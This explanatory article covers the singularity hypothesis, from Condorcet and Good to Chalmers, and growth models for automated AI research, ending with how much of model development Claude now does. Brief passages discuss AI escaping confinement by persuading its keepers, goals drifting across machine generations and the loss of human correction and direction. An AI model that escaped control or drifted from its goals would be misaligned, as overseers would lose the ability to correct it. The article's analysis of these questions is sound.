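# The technological singularity and the claim that self-managing AI would approach perfection without people

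## The claim, its history and its parts

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines able to design better machines cause a runaway rise in capability that people can no longer control or predict. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that this event will happen. The proposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps produce a more capable successor, which then does the same, with or without people's help. If this process compresses years of AI progress into months or less, it is called an intelligence explosion.

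People often add to the hypothesis the stronger claim that self-improving systems would come to manage themselves, configuring, repairing, optimising, protecting and improving themselves without people. On this view, their performance would come ever closer to perfection, and they would eventually need no human intervention. The writers usually cited for this claim do not defend all of it. Its parts come from different people who were arguing for different things.

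### Condorcet and the talk of perfection

The idea of perfection is the oldest part of the claim, and it originally concerned people, not machines. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet, in *Progress of the Human Mind*, a book he wrote while hiding from arrest during the Reign of Terror, held that nature "has set no term to the perfection of human faculties". In the closing chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, he based this on a feedback loop, arguing that progress in science improves teaching and that better teaching speeds up science. He thought a student leaving school in his day might already know more of the principles of mathematics than Newton had.

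Writing about the length of human life, Condorcet distinguished two meanings of "indefinite" progress. A quantity can keep rising towards a bound it never reaches, or it can eventually exceed any given number. He said nobody yet knew which of these described human improvement. The function 1 − 1/t, for example, rises forever but never reaches 1, while the logarithm of t rises forever, more and more slowly, and eventually passes every number. Neither curve accelerates, and someone who knows only that a system is still improving cannot tell which kind of curve it is on.

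Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, credits Condorcet with the earliest mathematical model of an intelligence explosion. The model builds on Condorcet's jury theorem. If n people each judge whether a statement is true, each is right with probability p greater than one half, and their errors are independent, then the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as n grows. With p = 0.6, the majority of three judges is right about 65 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 judges about 98 per cent. Prasad then adds that better group judgement improves instruction, which raises p, and health, which raises n, so group judgement improves further.

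The majority's accuracy does approach perfection, in the sense that its limit is 1. "Explosion" seems too strong a word for this, since the accuracy levels off as it nears that limit. The result also depends heavily on the judges being independent. If they all learned the same mistake from the same teacher, adding more judges does not help. Condorcet's loop also consists entirely of people.

### From technology in general to machines that design machines

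The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Ulam's 1958 obituary of von Neumann, *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary of the conversation, which was about technology in general and not machine intelligence.

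The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In the paper's abstract, Good predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, but he declined to guess on what principles. His claim that machines would do the designing does not imply that the designs converge on anything, and "unquestionably" does not allow for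 how much harder each improvement might be than the one before.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quoted that forecast but wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was interested in how little anyone could foresee past that point, which he called a singularity because "our old models must be discarded" there. Vinge listed four routes to it. One is a superintelligent computer on its own. The other three involve people: large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that user and computer count as one superhuman intelligence, and biological improvement of the brain. He also wrote that the hypothesis might fail if hardware growth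 leveled off because nobody had managed to automate the design work that further growth required.

Vinge expected a runaway "beyond any hope of control" and counted human extinction among the possible outcomes. That claim is about what people could control, which is a separate question from how close to perfect the machines would be.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, described a smoother change. In his model the rate of technological progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century brings about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (Ten decades of doubling give 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years.) Kurzweil says that growth stays finite and only looks vertical to people without enhancements. In his account, people remain involved by merging with their technology. In the questions and answers that accompany his book *The Singularity Is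 Near*, he set the date at 2045, after machines with access to their own design had begun to improve themselves in ever shorter cycles. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed that date and found that it appears to rest largely on extrapolated hardware progress and a guess about how much computation it would take to disrupt society. Kurzweil kept the 2045 date in a later book, according to The New Republic's *The Prophet*.

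Among modern authors, Kurzweil comes closest to speaking of perfection. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he described evolution as moving towards what people have called God, meaning infinite intelligence, creativity and love, "but never really reaching that ideal". Even this claim is weaker than it sounds, because a quantity that grows exponentially does not get closer to infinity in any ordinary sense; the remaining distance is always infinite.

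Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who placed himself in Good's camp, sorted these ideas into three schools, which he called accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good). He argued that the schools support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Kurzweil's strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, so its milestones can be dated in advance. Vinge's is that nobody can predict anything after smarter-than-human minds arrive. Good's is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, though progress need not be smooth. So anyone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both Vinge and Good.

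### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument that one can attack at specified points. He writes "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. In outline:

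1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So there will be AI++, within centuries or a little longer.

Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, whether a disaster, active prevention, or disinclination.

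Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will be able to simulate it closely, and a close simulation would behave intelligently. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. An opponent can answer that evolution needed an enormously complex history, or a great deal of luck, that nobody can reproduce.

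The second premise depends on how people create AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it so that it yields more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Neither is brain emulation, because past a certain point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Learning algorithms and ordinary programs do look extendible, and Chalmers expects that one of these will either produce AI directly or do so soon after another method does. Someone who rejects the premise would have to hold that humans are at or near a maximum of possible intelligence, or that the human ability to create intelligence stops at exactly the human level, and Chalmers finds neither very plausible.

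The third premise is Good's, rewritten as an induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If every system in the series can build a successor better than itself by at least δ, enough steps lead to AI++. The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He lists ways the thesis could fail: intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain yields only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on.

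In the diminishing case, those gains multiply to about 21 per cent in all, however many generations follow. Such a series of machines would improve forever and might need no human designers, but the limit it approached would be only about a fifth above its starting point.

Chalmers also notes that the argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so he limits it to scales that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Because there may be no single thing called intelligence to measure, he also restates the argument without that notion. The restatement uses a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a capacity H that people care about. If G explodes, H explodes only so far as it is correlated with G. He suggests that scientific ability is a likelier candidate for H than happiness. The restated argument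 still supports an explosion, but it no longer implies excellence at everything.

Good's intelligence explosion does not imply infinite intelligence either. Chalmers distinguishes it from a stricter sense of "singularity", in which speed and intelligence go to infinity at a definite date. A growth equation with this property is said to have finite-time divergence, which requires doubling times that shrink. For example, if the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics forbids this. His own argument needs only a limited number of steps, perhaps a hundred, and would still hold if progress then stopped.

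### Four claims in one

The conclusion that superintelligence will exist is thus a good deal smaller than the strong claim, which is easier to judge as four separate claims:

- Progress accelerates. In its demanding form this is self-sustaining acceleration: progress keeps speeding up although outside inputs, such as human labour and computing hardware, stay fixed.
- Performance approaches a perfect limit.
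- Self-management is complete. It covers every task the system depends on, so that no human link remains.
- Self-management is stable. It keeps working, and keeps serving the same goals, over many generations or a very long time.

Any of these parts can hold while another fails. Vinge's teams of people and computers, and Kurzweil's merger, are cases of acceleration in which people stay involved. Condorcet's growing jury approaches perfection without machines. A system might also run itself completely for years without improving. Or it might run itself completely but not stably, if each generation changed the goals slightly when building the next. Chalmers's induction covers the growth of intelligence from one machine to its successor, but not the preservation of goals. The gap between intelligence and goals also appears in what he calls "disinclination", where a machine is able to build a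 better one but may not be motivated to.

Acceleration and the approach to perfection conflict if both are measured on the same scale with a maximum. Gains on such a scale cannot keep growing forever, so a score that approaches 100 per cent without end must eventually slow down. Anyone who claims both must therefore measure acceleration on one scale, such as speed or the range of tasks a system can do, and perfection on another, such as the share of tasks it does without error. They then need a further argument that progress in speed or range drives errors towards zero. Chalmers treats this kind of correlation between capacities as an open question in each case.

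"No human intervention" can mean three things. It can mean no human labour, so that machines do all the work, including research. It can mean no human correction, so that nobody has to find and fix the system's mistakes. Or it can mean no human direction, so that nobody has to decide what the system is for or revise that decision later. Good's "last invention" claim is only about the labour of inventing.

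In one proposal that Vinge discusses, people stop inventing but go on correcting and directing the machines. The engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement impractical because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out. If he is right, people would lose the power to correct the machine, but it could still need correcting, since it may well make mistakes that people would badly want to fix.

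### Who holds what in 2026

Several leaders of AI companies now say that the singularity has begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has commenced", and in July 2026 he said that "we are now in the singularity". He described it as part of one long exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also said in July that it had arrived. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun in 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind more cautiously placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity".

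These dates fall inside Vinge's window and well ahead of Kurzweil's 2045. In 2010 Chalmers would have been surprised to see even human-level AI before about 2040. But the speakers have a commercial interest in such claims, and they may not mean the same event. Altman's single exponential is much closer to Kurzweil's picture than to Good's. Someone can also say that a transition has started without claiming that it will lead to complete or stable self-management, let alone perfection.

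Researchers were divided on the explosion argument well before these declarations. In a 2017 email survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 12 per cent thought it "quite likely" that the argument was broadly correct, 17 per cent "likely", 21 per cent "about even", 24 per cent "unlikely" and 26 per cent "quite unlikely". The survey predates the systems that Altman and Clark have in mind, so it is not a guide to current opinion. A September 2025 review of fifteen years of expert surveys found that most respondents expected artificial general intelligence by 2100. This finding is relevant to Chalmers's first premise but does not settle whether an explosion would follow.

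Sceptics mainly dispute the claim that improvement would accelerate. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, observe that improvement in a given technology tends to follow an S-curve, speeding up at first and then levelling off. Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who turned to brain research, accepts that machines might improve themselves, but he expects them to run into limits on how big and fast computers can be. Self-improvement would then only bring them a little sooner to a level they would have reached anyway. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's defence of it does not overcome the reasons to doubt it.

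## How self-improvement could accelerate, and what would stop it

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would follow once machines could design machines. The usual reply is that each improvement is harder to find than the last. Both effects can occur at once, and the outcome depends on which is stronger. Economists who study technological progress have an equation for comparing them.

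### From human researchers to automated ones

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe research in general. Without its constant factor, it reads:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, here the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

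Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ / A^β. With a fixed workforce and a positive β, the growth rate falls as A rises. If β is 0.5, for example, software that is four times as good improves half as fast in percentage terms. In fields from agriculture to computer chips, people have kept progress steady by adding more and more researchers.

If AI does all the research, a developer with a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many automated researchers when its software becomes twice as efficient, so L is proportional to A. The workforce could be very large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. An AI system uses around 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. OpenAI's chips could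 therefore do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's.

Replacing L with A makes the growth rate A^λ / A^β, which equals A^(λ−β). This rises with A only if λ is larger than β, meaning the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Economists call r the returns to research effort. When r is 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. When r is below 1, growth slows even though the researchers keep multiplying.

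Two cases show how much depends on a small difference. In both, β is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes six months.

- If λ is 0.6, r is 1.2. Each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 93 per cent, as long as the one before, so the second takes 5.6 months and the third 5.2. Infinitely many such doublings add up to 6 / (1 − 0.933) months, which is about 7.5 years. The equation has finite-time divergence.
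- If λ is 0.4, r is 0.8. Each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the one before, and after ten doublings the next one takes a full year. The growth rate sinks towards zero, although A itself never stops rising.

The first three doublings take about 17 months in one case and 19 in the other, so it would be hard to tell an explosion from a fade by measuring only those.

An r above 1 does not guarantee a fast explosion either. The pace depends on the difference between λ and β, which is only 0.1 in the first case, so the growth rate doubles once for every ten doublings of A. The software would have to become ten billion times better for progress to run ten times as fast as at the start, and it might well reach a physical or computational limit before that. Chan and colleagues point out that such limits mean r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how far away the limits are.

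### What the estimates of r are worth

Chan and colleagues rely mainly on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared the growth of research labour with the growth of software efficiency in three subfields of AI. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging the underlying figures gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated research would run at ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

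A λ of 1.40 is strange, though. It means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas in most models λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate work. If both λ and β were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

Other estimates of r are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several of them with its own. They include estimates by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden for computer vision, and by Ege Erdil and colleagues for computer chess.

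| Area | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |

Four of the five ranges include values above and below 1. The data come from years when computing power grew very quickly, and some software improvements help only on large machines, so crediting all the gains to software overestimates r. But most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, which could bias the result either way.

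Tadepalli also doubts that L should be proportional to A. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could do the work of one leading researcher, which he finds implausible. He therefore separates efficiency (how much research a given amount of computing does on the tasks AI can perform) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can perform at all). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same fixed stock of chips over more tasks, and the automated workforce does not grow. Self-sustaining acceleration needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

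Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the result depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Almost half of the uncertainty came from the rate at which efficiency is improving, for which published figures differ by a factor of ten.

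### A test for a loop that still includes people

So far the calculation has mostly assumed full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition that applies while people still do part of the work. They follow one improvement around the loop and multiply three responses, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent:

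(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, and progress speeds up with no additional people or chips. The first factor is r again. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and on that scale the third factor is about 6.5. The second factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must make AI research more than about 15 per cent more productive. One point is the gap between two successive versions of Anthropic's model Claude, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

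Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point a model gains actually raises productivity by about 9 per cent. They base this on reports from Anthropic staff that Claude made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Sixteen successive gains of 9 per cent multiply to about four. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

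The gap between the estimated 9 per cent and the 15 per cent threshold depends on how fast software efficiency is growing. The threshold assumes threefold growth a year, but the economists also list an estimate of tenfold, which counts every stage of development. With tenfold growth and the same research inputs, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which the estimated 9 per cent would already exceed. In a note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

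A loop may pass the test only for a while. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and that AI can improve only one. If AI makes that process almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are likely, because AI helps most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster.

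### Computing power, data and time

Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and experiments use chips. If the number of automated researchers doubles but the number of chips does not, the researchers may spend their time waiting for results. Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on the extent to which more thinking can replace more experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well computing power and researchers' labour can replace each other, using the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so companies should have shifted strongly towards computing if the two can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution (σ) is above 1 if labour can make up for missing computing power,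 and below 1 if each is of limited use without the other.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two ways of measuring computing. When they counted computing power directly, σ was 2.58, so labour and computing were good substitutes, and an explosion requires only that λ exceed β, as before. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. Those models had grown so much that each such experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments. An explosion would then require β to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as research proceeds. They find this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers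 could then set off an explosion without any AI.

Neither result is strong. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was always one third of training computing. This assumption weakens the second model more, because it fixes the number of large experiments, whose effect they wanted to measure. The disagreement is over how reliably small experiments predict what will work in large AI models, which companies could investigate.

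Training is also limited by chips and data. Some algorithms help only at a large scale, so better ones may be of little use until there are enough chips to run them. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 there will be too little internet text to sustain even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts that pass a check, but in biology the check may be a slow and expensive experiment.

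All of this leaves out AI's effect on the supply and quality of chips. If AI raises economic output, companies can buy more chips, and if it helps to design them, each chip can do more. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, model this wider loop and find that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive economic growth. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in producing final goods. The 13 per cent figure depends on the assumption that slow human tasks never hold back the rest. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, and say that explosive growth would then require new tasks to be automated fast enough to offset them. The wider loop is also slower, because building chip factories and power stations takes years.

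The original equation leaves out a bottleneck, which is time. In the equation, A improves continuously, and each tiny gain starts helping at once. In practice, a new model helps with research only after people or AI systems have designed, trained and tested it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one cycle of improvement the generation time, and shows that it greatly affects the mathematics.

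If A starts at 1 and grows by A² on each trip, its successive values are 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This is much faster than exponential growth, but if every trip takes three months, A is 1,806 after a year and still finite at every later date. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity in the time of a single trip. Ord proves that A can reach infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many trips fit into that time. The time per trip therefore has to shrink towards zero quickly enough, however large the gains per trip are.

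This makes the forecast of a tenfold speed-up in a year and a half look less secure. In that calculation, the third doubling of A takes under three months and the ninth takes about 16 days, while training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can improve a model after its main training or shorten the training itself, but Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence of how far either method can go.

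Ord thinks the generation time probably has a floor. Progress would then speed up as machines replaced people, settle into a faster exponential, and later level off. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he takes the possibility seriously. Even without an explosion, a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If research ran at ten times its present pace, each year would bring as much progress as a decade does now.

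### A divergence that had a date

A well-known growth equation of this kind gives an infinite world population on 13 November 2026. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in November 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the world's population over nearly two thousand years and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to the population itself. This means that dN/dt is proportional to N², where N is the number of people. Under this equation, each doubling takes half of the time left before the population becomes infinite. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the doubling time would shrink from about 30 years in 1960 to five years by 2016 and six months by late 2025.

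The exact day was a joke. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, he expected social, biological or ecological limits to stop the growth first.

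The formula predicted world population very well for more than thirty years. A 1987 follow-up paper, listed on the systems scientist Umpleby's website, is titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still slightly ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and had been falling for decades. The formula implied annual growth of about 2.7 per cent by 1990, while actual growth was below 2 per cent. An early surge had put the total ahead of the formula, so anyone who compared only totals would have kept seeing confirmation long after the acceleration had ended.

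The date was unreliable even as curve fitting. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve diverging around 2100, with a slightly different exponent, also fits the data reasonably well. A fitted divergence is good evidence that growth sped up during the period the data cover, but it is poor evidence about the date and cannot show that the cause of the acceleration will persist.

In this case the cause did not persist. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes a loop in which more people had more ideas, and the resulting technology supported more people. The loop broke when richer societies stopped turning their gains into larger families. Alexander suggests that AI could close it again, because money would then buy researchers directly. This is the step from L to A in the equation above, and it gives the AI case a mechanism that does not depend on any historical curve. But an AI loop could break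 in the same way if gains in software stopped turning into more research, even while scores on AI tests continued to rise.

### Harder ideas, growing complexity and S-curves

Thorstad's first argument against the singularity hypothesis is that new ideas take more and more research effort to find. For example, doubling chip density at the regular pace known as Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He argues that an AI system would face the same growing difficulty, and that a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have offered.

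Ideas do get harder to find, but β already accounts for this, and the chip example supports the case for acceleration. An 18-fold increase in research effort is only about four doublings, and chips went through around twenty doublings in the same period. That suggests an r of about 5 for chips, far above the threshold of 1. If chips could have done the research themselves, progress would have accelerated. Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer, because the estimates of r for AI software are much closer to 1.

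He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in players' ratings. One reply, drawn from Ord's discussion of measurement, is that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of winning, so the same record shows exponential progress in those odds. Neither scale is the true one. The self-improvement loop depends on how much more research a better system gets done, so Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate that directly.

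The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues that endless improvements could add up to only a bounded gain, a possibility Chalmers allowed for. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... This is mathematically correct, but the series needs more than 12,000 terms to reach 10. His example answers Walsh but doesn't support an explosion, because if each improvement took the same time, progress would keep slowing down even though it had no limit.

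Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves objected in their 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near* that software as capable as a person would require a deep scientific understanding of the mind. The further scientists look into a natural system such as the brain, the more special cases they find and the more new theories they need, and Allen and Greaves called the resulting slowdown the complexity brake. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design cannot be so complicated, because the genome that specifies it holds only about 50 million bytes once compressed.

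A better reply is that developers built today's AI systems by training large networks on data, without first working out how the brain thinks, so the brake did not apply where Allen and Greaves expected it. It may apply elsewhere, because if AI systems become harder to understand as they grow, the next improvement may be harder for both people and machines to find. In the equation, β would then rise as A rises, whereas the usual calculations hold it constant.

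The physicist Theodore Modis argues that growth in nature follows an S-curve, and that Kurzweil mistook the lower half of one for an endless exponential. The simplest S-curve comes from the equation dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where A is the growing quantity, k is its initial growth rate and K is its ceiling. When A is 1 per cent of the ceiling, growth is only 1 per cent slower than a pure exponential, which is too small a difference to notice in rough data.

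Early on, an S-curve is easy to mistake for an exponential, as Modis says, but it is also hard to tell from early data where the ceiling is, and so when growth will slow. Ord accepts that any real explosion would end in a plateau, but replies that if the plateau is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a model of explosive growth can still be accurate over nearly the whole climb. Kurzweil answered that a new technology tends to start its S-curve as the old one levels off. This has often happened, but it is not guaranteed to happen again.

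### Fast improvement and perfect performance

None of these models includes a term for accuracy. In most of them, A stands for efficiency, the amount of work a given quantity of computing can do. If a system gets one answer in twenty wrong and becomes a thousand times cheaper to run, it will produce a thousand times as many wrong answers for the same money if nothing else changes. It could spend some of the savings on checking its work, but the speed of efficiency growth doesn't determine whether checking removes the errors.

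Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, and broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI development. Gains in software efficiency could therefore accelerate for years while the same systems remained mediocre at work where success is harder to measure.

An explosion could also stop before reaching the best possible performance. Ord lists several possible stopping points, including the limits of one type of chip, one family of algorithms, or the available training data. It might also stall because of some weakness in the AI system that started it, or because the growing system became too complex to improve. Two explosions with different starting points could end at different levels, both well below any ideal.

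Ord does describe one case in which divergence and perfection coincide. Suppose A is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If A goes to infinity on a certain date, the system's success rate reaches 100 per cent then, and nothing physically impossible has happened. But this result covers only the kind of task used to measure A. The system could still fail at other work, and a rival might do the same tasks with far less computing power.

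## Which parts of the loop still need people

The growth equation automates research all at once by replacing L with A, but a company automates it task by task, and the tasks that people still do limit the overall speedup. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If people do a share h of the work and AI does the rest s times faster than before, the whole job goes 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s) times as fast. When h is 10 per cent and AI works ten times faster, the job goes about five times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only ten times as fast. Complete self-management requires h to be zero, so a company could automate 90 per cent of its research and speed up a great deal while still being far from self-managing.

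### From choosing a problem to releasing a model

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how much Claude now helps to build its successors. The figures cover most steps in making a model, but they may be flattering because they come from the company's own records and Claude did some of the grading.

Work starts with choosing a problem, and people still mostly do this. Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about goals, and says people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The company doubts that this will slow progress much, because ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Even if Claude never learned to choose problems well, each researcher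 could direct far more work than before. This is a good argument for faster progress, but people would still be choosing the problems.

The next step in the loop is designing experiments. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026, or about 17 more of the 129.

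In all 129 moments, however, the researcher had chosen badly. In another 127, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If we take the 64 and 20 per cent figures at face value and assume that every decision is either poor or strong, more than two thirds of researchers' decisions would have to be poor for the model to beat them overall. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence than either number alone, because both were measured on the same moments.

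Whole research projects are harder for AI agents than single steps. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a test in which agents tackled the research questions of unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and human researchers graded their work. The agents could set up experiments, but they chose hypotheses poorly and kept following approaches that had plainly failed. Agents did much better in an AI safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026. They designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric.

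Writing code is the most automated step. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is measured in lines of code without accounting for quality. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

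Evidence from outside Anthropic gives some reason for caution about the quality of AI-written code. METR reported in a March 2026 entry in its *Notes* that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automated tests. The agents in that study were older than Anthropic's current ones, so the proportion is probably different now, but code that passes the tests still may not be fit to merge.

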